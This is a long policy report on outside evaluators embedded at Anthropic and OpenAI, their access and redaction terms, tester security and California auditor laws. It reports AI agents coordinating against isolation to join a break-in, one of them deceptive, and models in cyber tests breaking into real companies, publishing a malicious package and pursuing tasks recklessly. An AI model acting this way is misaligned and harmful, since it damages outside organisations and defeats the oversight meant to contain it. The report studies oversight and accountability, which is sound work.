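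Three people could not have read all the transcripts. Many were several million tokens long. Even at one million tokens each, or about 750,000 words, reading at 250 words a minute would take one person 50 hours per transcript and about 36 working years for all 1,300. The team therefore had AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, using about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI.

Sol was a risky choice for the analysis because about 5 percent of the agents in the attack were also running it. The analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages and made some serious mistakes. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to accept the viewpoint of the agents they were studying, and one failed to make clear that an agent's behavior was malicious and deceptive. The team didn't notice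 Sol lying but wasn't confident it would have caught any lies. A rival company's model might have been less likely to hide Sol's misconduct, but OpenAI would have had to let that model read its confidential records.

The investigation found that about 1,200 agents were communicating with one another even though OpenAI had meant to isolate them, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. These broad findings are probably more reliable than the report's anecdotes about individual agents, because the AI analysts selected and summarized many of the anecdotes and the team couldn't always read enough of a transcript to verify them.

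OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, although the private version had more than 100, and removed some details of how the main model was trained and used. The report opens with a statement that OpenAI redacted nothing else that was important to the conclusions. Without such a statement, readers can't tell whether a redaction hides a trivial detail or the main evidence.

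The investigators also admitted that they worried about discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders in after an incident. This concern affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. A developer can therefore influence a report without using its right to redact.

### Anthropic's three tiers

In the week of October 12, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared the findings might reveal trade secrets. One person familiar with the talks said the information companies most want to protect can also be relevant to a model's risks. Another said Anthropic had recently become more open in the negotiations. On October 14, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits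 on access. Anthropic announced its own scheme the next day.

The scheme has three tiers:

- Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- Those in the second tier receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, but the evaluator can challenge them in public.
- The third tier adds access similar to an employee's, with much the same publication rights as the second.

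METR is the only evaluator in the third tier so far, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Six of its researchers have Anthropic laptops, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of the company's risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can remove only narrowly defined categories of information, including customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. METR can tell the public what kind of information was removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified.

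Suppose METR concluded that a new design made a model's reasoning harder to monitor. Anthropic could remove the description of the design but not the conclusion. METR could add that it considered the missing details essential, and a regulator with the power to request them could then do so. Readers still couldn't judge the evidence themselves, but they would know the two sides disagreed about it.

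Limits on access are harder for outsiders to notice than redactions. Reuters reports that METR's team can't see customer data, privileged documents or model architecture, so METR can't dispute the removal of facts it would have learned only from that material. The exception for privileged documents could be important after an incident, because many of the most useful records might be privileged if a company's lawyers directed the internal inquiry. There is no sign that Anthropic has used the exception in this way, but METR could help readers by reporting how often it comes up.

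SecureBio is in the first tier. Its review of the chemical and biological weapons chapter in Anthropic's August risk report follows its published pilot review of the previous report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and stronger publication rights after this review. Until then, readers should be careful with a favorable first-tier review. If five reviews were favorable and five unfavorable, and a company blocked four of the unfavorable ones, the public would see five favorable reviews and one unfavorable one. Nothing suggests that Anthropic has blocked a review, but the terms allow it to.

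The rights of Faculty, Accenture's AI business, are less clear. In September, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) described embedded evaluators as having access comparable to an employee's and presented the partnership as a step toward that. In October, Anthropic said that its partnerships other than METR's were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights, so Faculty doesn't yet have the access described in September.

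Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Spread evenly, Anthropic's $1 billion would be $200 million a year, about nine times the estimated cost of permanent six-person teams at eight developers. The companies must be planning something much larger than one embedded team, perhaps including tools and services for Accenture's other clients.

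Anthropic is also in early discussions with several other organizations, including Hugging Face, according to the Anthropic post that announced METR's access. Hugging Face has a strong interest in how developers control their agents, but it doesn't specialize in risk assessment as METR does, so its role might be quite different.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI organized its program around four separate projects. The assessors receive some of the resources that OpenAI's own researchers use, such as unfinished models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, but only to the extent that each project requires. All the projects concern whether models behave as intended and whether OpenAI would notice if they didn't. None assesses the company as a whole.

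Apollo Research has the most detailed published terms. Six of its researchers will examine four claims about OpenAI's models in two stages and write two reports. As thezvi quotes them from OpenAI's announcement, the claims are that training did not encourage models to subvert the controls on them, that strong tests do not bring out such behavior, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Apollo will receive relevant code, data and records of training runs, and can query intermediate versions of models. But its access covers only agreed claims, models and periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI can withhold material that is technically infeasible to provide, would create a security risk or is valuable intellectual property, but it agreed not to withhold anything merely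 because it might look bad.

The rules on interviews are stricter. OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may talk to, although Apollo can suggest candidates. The assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any other employee who approaches them, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee might decide not to raise a concern about a manager because the company would learn of the contact.

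Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, an employee might tell Apollo that a monitoring system had been off for a week. If Apollo had the logs for that week and found a gap, it could report the failure. If the logs fell outside the agreed period, it would need OpenAI's attestation. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could say so and explain how this limited its conclusions, but it couldn't repeat the employee's claim. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and employees' honest mistakes, but a true statement may stay private if the only proof is in records that Apollo can't see.

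OpenAI can ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but cannot request a removal simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how each redaction affects its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. It calls its freedom to describe the conditions and limits of its work "meta-transparency" and considers it essential to the pilot. These rights should prevent a narrow investigation from being mistaken for a thorough one, if readers read the limitations section.

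Transluce will review the tests OpenAI uses to check whether models deceive people, manipulate them or cheat on tasks. For six weeks from early December, its staff will have access to a handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts and some of OpenAI's written safety cases. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says OpenAI must approve each member of the team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can request more access during the pilot, and will report its requests and which ones OpenAI declined.

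Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and "other non-public information". Most of what an embedded tester learns is non-public, so this wording covers far more than Anthropic's list. Transluce can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the unredacted report.

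Transluce also can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though it will have access to at least one. This is a serious gap, because about 95 percent of the agents in the Hugging Face attack were running a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release. Under these terms, if Transluce had found a warning sign in that model, it could have told the committee but not Hugging Face or the public.

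METR's main project concerns OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and is rewarded for success. METR will look for misbehavior, including cases that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. It can set its own priorities and choose its experiments within limits the two sides agree on. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope is "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October, according to Mother Jones. METR had wanted its researchers to have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. The two organizations have only preliminarily agreed to a second project, which would also test OpenAI's monitoring.

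Goodfire will analyze what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers find and correct problems. It will publish some of what it learns, but thezvi thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. He also cites The Information's report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but a regulator shouldn't count it as an independent assessment of the company.

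The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with the two OpenAI agreements that have the clearest published terms.

| | Anthropic: METR | OpenAI: Apollo Research | OpenAI: Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Four claims about models subverting controls | OpenAI's tests of model behavior |
| Team and length | Six staff | Six staff for four months | Six weeks; OpenAI approves each team member |
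| Internal access | Similar to Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Agreed claims, models and periods | A handful of models, selected tests and documents |
| Contact with employees | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Staff whom OpenAI selects; others only with its involvement | Researchers OpenAI has approved in advance |
| Possible redactions | Narrow categories, including customer data, privileged information and architecture | Confidential information, including evidence, but not just because it is unfavorable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
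| Unreleased models | No general ban on publication | Access to some | No published results on internal-only models |
| If the tester disagrees | Can dispute redactions publicly | Can explain how redactions affect its conclusions | Can appeal to a board committee and disclose the effect on its conclusions |

### Did OpenAI keep Altman's promise?

On September 12, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems, but the agreements don't provide it. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's, and Apollo calls its pilot a first step toward broader rights. According to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*, Apollo believes that a truly independent evaluation needs all the relevant data, logs and documents, even those the developer would like to hide. In an example the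 article attributes to John Steidley of the nonprofit Palisade Research, a model may do well on a test of whether it resists being shut down, but only the training records can show whether its developer trained it to pass.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She said none of them can read the company's internal Slack messages. Those messages could reveal a problem that no assessor thought to ask about, such as engineers complaining that a monitor keeps failing. Mother Jones also objects that OpenAI has the final say over much of what the assessors investigate. Mother Jones's publisher is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the assessors' own announcements support the magazine's main points about access.

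OpenAI replied that there are currently no standards for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Anthropic had written in September that nobody had set standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, so the lack of standards doesn't explain why OpenAI's terms are so much narrower than Anthropic's. OpenAI could also have measured its terms against Altman's promise, since it knows what its employees can see.

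A better defense of the agreements would be that OpenAI is starting with limited projects and will expand them if they go well. Transluce and OpenAI already intend to do a fuller assessment with deeper access in early 2027, though they haven't settled the details. The agreements may also satisfy the White House Accord, which asks for less than Altman promised. Thezvi accepts this and welcomes the choice of testers, but he fears OpenAI is quietly replacing the stronger commitment with the weaker one.

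OpenAI's dismissal of three employees who had worked on safety added to that suspicion in October. The three later said they worried that the company was retreating from its promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in. After the November announcement, he called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to walk back quietly. He argued that auditors need the same access as employees and shouldn't just be hired for a specific job.

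OpenAI says publicly that the program is a first phase and that its terms will improve. Boise State Public Radio gives no reason for the dismissals, so the dismissals are weak evidence that OpenAI wanted to avoid outside scrutiny. Dismissed employees may also resent the company, but Korbak's description of the access matches the terms that Apollo and Transluce published, so readers can check it without taking his side on why he lost his job.

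### How far does the comparison with bank examiners hold?

Anthropic compares METR's team with the examiners inside large banks, and the comparison fairly describes the daily work. Both groups work on site, see confidential records and talk to staff throughout the year, so they have a chance to notice problems before a formal report is due.

The comparison with bank examiners is much weaker on power, because examiners can demand records by law and their agency can order a bank to change its practices. METR stays at Anthropic's invitation and can only ask for records or changes. It could describe a refusal in its report, but it couldn't make Anthropic act on a finding.

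Anthropic could make the commitment somewhat harder to abandon by adding it to its safety framework. California requires large developers to follow their frameworks, so removing METR while the promise was still in force could lead to a penalty. The company could amend the framework first, but it would have to do so publicly.

The teams are also small. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, argues that six people can't audit a frontier AI company. Large banks have teams of resident examiners, rotating staff and decades of established procedure. Krell expects METR's team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents and to leave some things unreviewed. In the same article, John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called Anthropic's decision the best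 news he had seen all week.

Krell's point is a good reason not to treat METR's silence on a subject as approval. Six people can still investigate a few questions well if they choose the questions carefully and say what they left out. AI agents can help with the reading, but the Hugging Face investigators' experience suggests that people would have to check much of that work.

METR has one advantage over bank examiners, which is that it can publish its conclusions. American regulators generally keep examiners' reports confidential, but customers, legislators and other researchers can read METR's conclusions and react to them. METR depends on that publicity because it has no legal powers. A company willing to ignore bad publicity would have little to fear from an embedded evaluator, while a bank that did so would still have to obey its regulator.

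### First results and the other developers

METR's assessment of how much AI is accelerating research at Anthropic appears to be the first major result since its team moved in. Boise State Public Radio describes a recent report that Anthropic was using AI to speed up model development significantly. The report raised concern about how close leading companies are to having AI build more powerful models on its own. Anthropic heavily redacted METR's evidence, which shows that publication rights that look generous in an announcement may leave readers with little evidence for a conclusion.

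OpenAI's new agreements had produced no published findings by early December. Transluce's six weeks end in January. Apollo didn't say when its pilot would begin, but it would run until at least mid-March 2027 even if it started on the day of the announcement. Each report will probably appear some time after the work ends, because OpenAI has to review it for confidential information first.

Google, Meta and xAI signed the same White House Accord, but none appears to have announced an embedded team by early December. Google and Meta have previously given outsiders some internal access, during the one-month Frontier Risk Report exercise. METR stated that participating companies made no redactions important to its conclusions other than those noted in the report. The exercise is a useful precedent, but it gave testers much less access than an embedded team would have.

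## What does a developer need before it lets a tester in?

Developers want testers who know things their own staff don't, keep secrets, finish before the release decision, take little of their engineers' time and let them correct mistakes. Since the summer of 2026, they have also had to worry about whether the tests are safe. Models from four developers broke into real organizations during cybersecurity tests involving Irregular because the test machines were connected to the internet by mistake.

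### What developers ask for

In a 2025 report, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of frontier developers, asks testers for rigorous methods, expertise in the relevant risk and the ability to protect sensitive information. Testers must show they can protect it before they receive privileged access. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic's October 2026 criteria for evaluators are expertise, independence, enough access to see how the company trained its models, and freedom to publish. The Forum's list is mostly about whether a tester is competent and safe to admit, while Anthropic's is more about whether outsiders will believe the findings.

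The Frontier Model Forum says few people combine skill in testing AI with deep knowledge of a field such as biology. Anthropic also wants evaluators who can tell when a test has failed, for example because a model is only pretending to be aligned. A developer may use this expertise by having the tester design tests for the developer's own staff to run. Another firm should review those tests so that the designer isn't judging its own work.

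To protect secrets, the Forum wants testers to receive only the information they need. OpenAI requires a non-disclosure agreement and by default shares only models intended for the public or ready for release. Anthropic withholds its models' architecture partly because evaluators may also work for other companies, according to Clubic. That concern is reasonable, since a tester with several clients could accidentally pass one client's ideas to another. But the developer usually decides what the tester needs, and the tester can't request records it doesn't know about.

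A result that arrives after launch can't affect the decision to release. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* gives a typical turnaround of 48 to 72 hours, during which the firm runs thousands of simulations or more on several models. Such deadlines favor testers who don't ask for more time, even when a careful test needs it. Testers could build and check the test environment weeks ahead, leaving only the final runs for the last few days.

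Outside tests also take up the developer's staff time. Anthropic has said that working with METR required significant science and engineering support. A tester with reusable software and a standard list of requests needs less of this support. But a tester that tries too hard not to burden the developer may not ask the extra question that would expose a problem. A tester that runs everything on the developer's tools may also miss errors in those tools.

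Developers also want to correct errors before publication. OpenAI reviews testers' publications for factual accuracy as well as confidentiality, and the contract terms it released in 2025 require its approval before they publish. A developer often knows better than the tester how a system works, but it could also dispute an unwelcome conclusion by calling it inaccurate. A fairer arrangement would give the developer a fixed period to send written corrections, leave the final wording to the tester and require disclosure of any important changes.

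### Tests that reached real organizations

Irregular builds simulated networks in which a model plays a hacker and must find hidden information. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its cybersecurity test runs for similar behavior. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, describes how three Claude models gained unauthorized access to three real organizations in tests that used Irregular's environment.

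In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems ran, then used stolen credentials to get further into a security company's systems. An unreleased research model broke into a third company's application but stopped when it concluded the target was real. The two organizations Anthropic had reached by July 30 had not noticed the intrusions.

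Anthropic's search missed some transcripts. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, which had happened in January in a test built by the same partner. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts from many kinds of work and found no other case as serious.

The other three developers disclosed their cases separately:

- OpenAI reported on August 4 that a model had broken into a real website with the same name as a fictional target. Irregular had notified the company on July 29, and OpenAI said Irregular had found no impact beyond the site's own data.
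- Meta confirmed a case the same week. It had learned of the problem from Irregular, according to StartupCafe's *Un startup din Israel, în centrul incidentelor de securitate cibernetică*, and EDRM (2026) reports that Meta attributed it to a misconfiguration by its evaluator.
- Google confirmed in September that Gemini had hacked three companies in May during a test run by Irregular, according to a press report quoted by Willison (2026).

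The public learned of the cases over about seven weeks. Constantin (2026) reports in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that Irregular says it told all four developers in late July. Anthropic, however, says it found its own incidents and notified Irregular on July 27.

### Who was responsible?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Irregular agree that the internet connection was already open, so the models did not have to break out of a sealed environment. In its own tests, Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it had no internet access, but the environment Irregular had built gave it access. Anthropic calls this a misunderstanding between the two companies and says neither knew of the misconfiguration. It admits that either company could have checked the connection beforehand or read the logs more thoroughly, and says it is making repairs as if it alone were responsible.

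Irregular admits to "human oversight" in choosing a fictional company name that matched a real domain, and says it unintentionally made internet access available. Its chief executive, Dan Lahav, said more directly at a Bloomberg event in London that the isolation controls "were not set up as they were intended", and blamed human error and time pressure, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*.

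These statements suggest that Irregular was mainly responsible for the faulty configuration and that its clients were responsible for relying on it without checking. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) concedes the second point. The company had relied largely on a single layer of defense, and third-party evaluations were the main gap in its monitoring. It generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts. If six of a company's transcripts contain a break-in and it reviews a random 5 percent of all its transcripts, it has about a 26 percent chance of seeing at least one of the six.

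Irregular's public account is less complete than Anthropic's. Irregular says that every disclosure concerns the same issue, which came from "a single evaluation scenario", but Anthropic says its first three incidents each involved a different scenario. One wrong setting could have affected several scenarios, but Irregular doesn't explain the discrepancy. It also declined to tell Martin (2026) whether other clients were affected (*Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*).

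Irregular wrote that it had waited for all relevant customers to comment publicly before publishing its account. The Blaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026) dates that account to August 14, about five weeks before Google's confirmation. If the date and wording are right, readers would have wrongly concluded that no developer was involved beyond those that had already commented.

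The firm adds that such incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. The risk in any one run is low, but it adds up for a business that does thousands of them. At a rate of 1 in 20,000, a tester that ran 5,000 simulations on each of ten models would expect two or three break-ins.

The models' behavior contributed too. In July Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, but it has partly changed its view and now believes the models reasoned in a biased way about whether their targets were real and pursued the task recklessly. When it recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. Testers therefore can't count on a model to notice their mistake and stop. METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents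 over an initial eight weeks.

### Stricter rules for cyber tests

Irregular disabled the affected test, reviewed its logs and set up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment. It plans to document each test's setup with the client, check names again before each run and publish a white paper on safe testing. OpenAI promised to review how it approves internet access and weaker safeguards in outside tests. It also promised to review when testers must stop a run or report an incident.

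Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models and resumed them under new rules. Testers should by default run these tests in an isolated environment with no internet access and verify the isolation before each test. They should confirm that the task has a solution, because a model that can't complete a task may try to get around its limits. The prompt should explicitly instruct the model on what it may and may not touch, rather than just describe the environment. A monitor should watch each run as it happens, end any run that goes out of bounds and alert a person.

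A test without internet access may understate what a model can do, because real attackers use the internet. Both Lahav and UK AISI have argued for controlled internet access in some tests. When something goes wrong, prompt detection limits how long the harm continues. UK AISI had its own incident in July, when models deliberately given internet access went beyond the authorized targets. According to OpenAI, UK AISI's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers three days after the evaluation began, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. The earliest known incident in Irregular's environment went undetected from January to August.

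OpenAI and Anthropic have said they will keep working with Irregular, which has about 35 employees. StartupCafe describes it as one of the few firms that specialize in advanced security evaluations of AI models. Irregular may have kept these clients because they had few alternatives. If so, their decision to stay would be a poor reason for a regulator to trust the firm.

### METR's two security incidents

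A tester also has to protect what its clients give it from theft. On August 31, METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents, which it described as near-misses. In March, attackers stole a key that gave METR access to public models. Over three weeks, they used about $600,000 worth of credits that the developer had given METR for free.

The key was on a researcher's personal cloud server, where a flaw in an AI-written program had turned off the login check. METR didn't notice the theft sooner because its own tests use so much computing power that heavy use looked normal. It also had no bill to alert it, since the credits were free, and it couldn't set a spending limit on the key.

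In May, a group of attackers searched METR's public systems for weaknesses. At the time, METR's public tool for viewing test transcripts had a bug that could have exposed unpublished data. The tool's database contained some sensitive model output that should not have been there. An independent security researcher reported the bug, and METR took the tool offline and paid a reward. METR found no sign that the attackers had discovered the bug or seen non-public data.

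In a February post, METR (2026) describes security rules that let researchers see transcripts only from models they are authorized to use and that restrict most services to approved devices. METR also holds a SOC 2 Type I certification, based on an outside accountant's opinion on whether security controls are suitably designed at one point in time. A Type II report would be better evidence for a client because it examines whether the controls worked over a period of months.

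After the incidents, METR hired a security lead, separated its public applications from its internal systems, added alerts for unusual spending and paid its security consultant to attack its systems. The disclosure is also useful evidence about METR, because it explains the causes, the data at risk and the repairs. A client learns more from this than from a tester's claim that it has never had an incident, since the tester may just not have noticed one.

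### What a tester should be able to show

The incidents suggest what a developer or regulator could reasonably ask a tester to prove. The table lists these items, but it is not an existing standard.

| Requirement | Evidence to ask for | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated test environments | A signed check of network access before each evaluation, a written list of permitted targets, and a monitor that can stop a run | The open connections in Irregular's tests |
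| Vetted staff | Identity and conflict checks, confidentiality agreements, and a record of who can see which client's material | Leaks and theft by insiders |
| Protected keys and data | Short-lived keys, spending alerts, a Type II report and regular attacks by outside security specialists | METR's stolen key and exposed database |
| Rules for dangerous findings | A written procedure for who may see a finding, whom the tester warns and who approves publication | A test result that would help an attacker |
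| Incident disclosure | Deadlines for warning victims, clients and regulators, and a contract that allows this | Seven weeks of separate announcements |
| Insurance | A policy that covers damage to outsiders caused by a model during a test | Victims whom a small tester couldn't compensate |

Letting the developer vet the tester's staff could compromise the tester's independence, because the developer could reject a critic on vague security grounds. The tester could instead hire an outside firm to do the checks, and the developer could give written reasons for any objection.

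The developer and the tester need rules for handling dangerous findings before the test begins. Apollo Research treats every new project as secret by default and requires a case for making it more public. That protects the public from harmful details, but it could also hide embarrassing results, so the tester should separate harmful details from results that are only embarrassing. For example, it could publish that a model helps with a dangerous task but withhold the prompts that made it do so.

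Incident disclosure is the hardest item to agree on, because clients want to control when bad news comes out. Irregular timed its public account to respect its customers' disclosures. A tester's contract should let it warn victims and other affected clients immediately without the first client's permission, even if the public account comes later.

A tester's insurance may not cover a cyber test that goes wrong. Some policies exclude deliberate intrusion into computer systems, and an insurer might argue that the exclusion applies because the tester told the model to break in. The tester should ask the insurer in advance whether the policy would pay if a model attacked the wrong company.

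These requirements will be hardest on small testers. Two full-time security specialists would make up 20 percent of a ten-person firm but only 4 percent of a 50-person firm. Small testers could share a secure facility with each other or work in the developer's, although working in the developer's makes them more dependent on it.

### Legal risk and safe harbors

A safe harbor is a promise or law that protects people from legal action if they meet certain conditions. Good-faith testers ask for one because their work can look like misuse. A tester who tries to get past a model's safeguards may break the product's terms of use and lose their account. If they access a computer system without permission, they may also face a lawsuit or prosecution under anti-hacking laws such as the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Testers who work without a developer's invitation have the least protection, although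 they are the most independent of the developer.

Developers protect testers mainly through contracts, which permit testers to attack the model within agreed limits. The contract excerpts that OpenAI published also let a tester disclose what a law or court order requires, provided that it tries to limit the disclosure and lets OpenAI take part in the proceeding. The excerpts don't mention voluntary warnings to a regulator or include a promise to defend testers against claims by outsiders, though other clauses may cover both.

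A developer can promise not to sue a tester, but it can't make that promise for a public prosecutor or for a company its model has broken into. Only a law could protect testers from both. A contract would therefore have given Irregular little protection from the owner of the real website. Martin asked Irregular, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta whether any victims were considering legal action and whether law enforcement had contacted them, but none answered.

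The main objection to such a law is that immunity could excuse carelessness. Suppose a check before a test costs $5,000 and removes a 1-in-1,000 chance of doing $10 million of damage to strangers. The expected damage is $10,000, so a tester liable for the damage has good reason to run the check, while a tester with full immunity saves $5,000 by skipping it.

A narrower safe harbor could avoid most of this problem. It could protect testers from being sued by the developer or losing their accounts if they stay within a stated scope, take set precautions and report incidents quickly. People harmed by the testing would keep their right to compensation. Irregular would have had no protection against a claim over the attacked website, but a researcher who got around a chatbot's refusals and privately reported the method would be protected.

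The conditions would have to be specific, or testers would learn only in court whether they had been careful enough. Anthropic's rules for cyber tests are specific enough to serve as a starting point. But if developers wrote the conditions, they could make them so expensive to meet that only the testers they already work with would qualify.

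## Who decides which testers are qualified?

Developers choose most of their outside testers, and neither the EU nor any American state licenses organizations to test frontier models. Illinois law briefly describes a qualified auditor and leaves the developer to find one. California will require some AI auditors to register starting in 2029, and it plans a voluntary designation for auditors with proven expertise in AI risk. The FRONTIER Act would create federal licenses, but Congress hasn't passed it.

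### Clauses, registers, licenses and inspections

A legislature can write the qualifications into law. This costs the state almost nothing and excludes nobody in advance, but an auditor's qualifications might go unchecked until a bad audit leads to a dispute. A public register shows who is in business and gives people somewhere to send complaints. Unless officials examine applicants, though, registration shows little more than that an auditor filled in a form and paid a fee.

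Under a licensing system, a regulator assesses each applicant before it starts work and can later bar it from testing. The regulator needs a standard to apply and staff who understand it. Accreditation leaves the job of assessing testers to a specialist body, which checks their competence against a published technical standard.

A licensed or accredited tester can still do careless work. To detect this, someone has to review its files after an assessment and check whether the evidence supported the conclusion, as the PCAOB does with American accounting firms.

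| Method | Who judges the tester | When | What it can miss | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clause in a law or code | The developer, and perhaps later a regulator or court | When the developer hires | A weak choice that nobody challenges | Illinois; EU Code of Practice |
| Public register | The state, mainly after complaints | After registration | Incompetence that nobody reports | California AB 1405 |
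| Voluntary designation | A state agency | Before designation | Weak auditors who never apply but keep working | California SB 813 |
| Compulsory license | A regulator | Before work starts | Careless work later | FRONTIER Act (proposed) |
| Accreditation | A specialist body | Before recognition, then at intervals | Whether the test answers the right question | ISO/IEC 17025 |
| Inspection | A public oversight body | After an assessment | Problems in work it doesn't sample | PCAOB, for financial audits |

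### California's register

Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405 and SB 813 on September 9, 2026. Both laws regulate the people who carry out audits, but neither makes a developer buy one. The CBS News headline *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* is therefore misleading.

AB 1405 creates the register and, from January 1, 2029, bars anyone from offering, selling or conducting a "covered AI audit" without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. An auditor who checks whether a developer follows its safety framework, as SB 53 requires, would therefore need to register. A laboratory that measures a model's knowledge of virology for a system card probably would not, because it tests the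 model, not the company's controls.

Some of the first covered audits may concern child safety rather than catastrophic risk. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026) describes another new law, SB 1119, which requires independent child-safety audits of companies that operate companion chatbots.

To register under AB 1405, an auditor supplies its contact details, any accreditations, a list of the California laws it audits under and a description of its services in no more than 500 words. It also submits a standard operating procedure that names the standards it uses and explains any claim that its methods are accurate. The agency publishes this information with a notice that registration is not an endorsement. AB 1405 does not require auditors to pass an exam or officials to check whether the procedure works.

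Registered auditors must follow these rules:

- They can't audit a company if a financial, business, employment or other tie would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. Reasonable pay for the audit doesn't count as such a tie.
- They can't evaluate a system or control that they materially designed, developed, implemented or operated for the client.
- They can't assign someone who, in the past 12 months, worked for the client and had a material role in the subject of the audit. Nobody on the audit may seek a job with the client while it is under way.
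- Their report must give the scope, the results and the supporting evidence, suggest remedies for deficiencies where appropriate, and state whether the client followed its own safety standards. It must also describe anything the auditor couldn't assess and any material gaps in access.
- They must keep their reports and evidence for at least 10 years.

An earlier version of the bill barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The enacted version omits that rule, so an auditor could seek a job with a client days after signing a favorable report on it. The law also lets a developer choose its auditor and drop that auditor the following year.

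The rule on gaps in access is more demanding. An auditor who asked for server logs and never received them would have to disclose that in the report. But the auditor only has to give the report to the client, and AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to publish it or send it to the state.

The agency may investigate an auditor after a report of misconduct. It can remove the auditor from the register after giving notice and a chance to correct the problem or contest the removal. It doesn't have to inspect auditors who have drawn no complaints, so California could repeat New York City's experience with hiring software. But AB 1405 forbids auditors from silencing or punishing employees who report them, and employees are the people most likely to know about a careless audit.

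Licensed accountants also have to register, but they can follow their own profession's rules on independence and reporting instead of the state's. If the agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, it notifies the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates. The Board may need help evaluating biological tests, since its expertise is in reviewing audit files.

### Voluntary designation

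SB 813 creates the higher level, for auditors that the agency designates as independent verification organizations (IVOs). GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) defines an IVO as an auditor with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of an AI system. The agency must write the detailed criteria, considering at least how an applicant assesses risk, whether it employs or engages people with enough technical expertise, how it handles conflicts of interest, and whether it is free from the control of the companies it assesses. A developer can pay an IVO at market rates but can't make the payment depend on the result.

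The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation. It must consider false statements, poor records, conflicts of interest, failures to follow appropriate standards, and lapses in cybersecurity. A theft like that of METR's key could therefore put a designation at risk.

Each IVO will report annually to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on changes to its funding and governance, but it doesn't have to report what it found at the companies it assessed.

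Mondaq (2026) describes designation as a level on top of registration, but the text of SB 813 is less clear. The bill defines an IVO as a kind of auditor, yet an IVO can register without auditing compliance with state law. This exception would suit organizations such as METR and SecureBio, which mostly study risk, but the agency will have to decide how the exception will work.

Sen. Jerry McNerney's office calls SB 813 a voluntary framework. Auditors don't have to become independent verification organizations (IVOs), developers don't have to hire one, and auditors without the designation can do the same work. The designation is therefore closer to a professional certificate than to a license.

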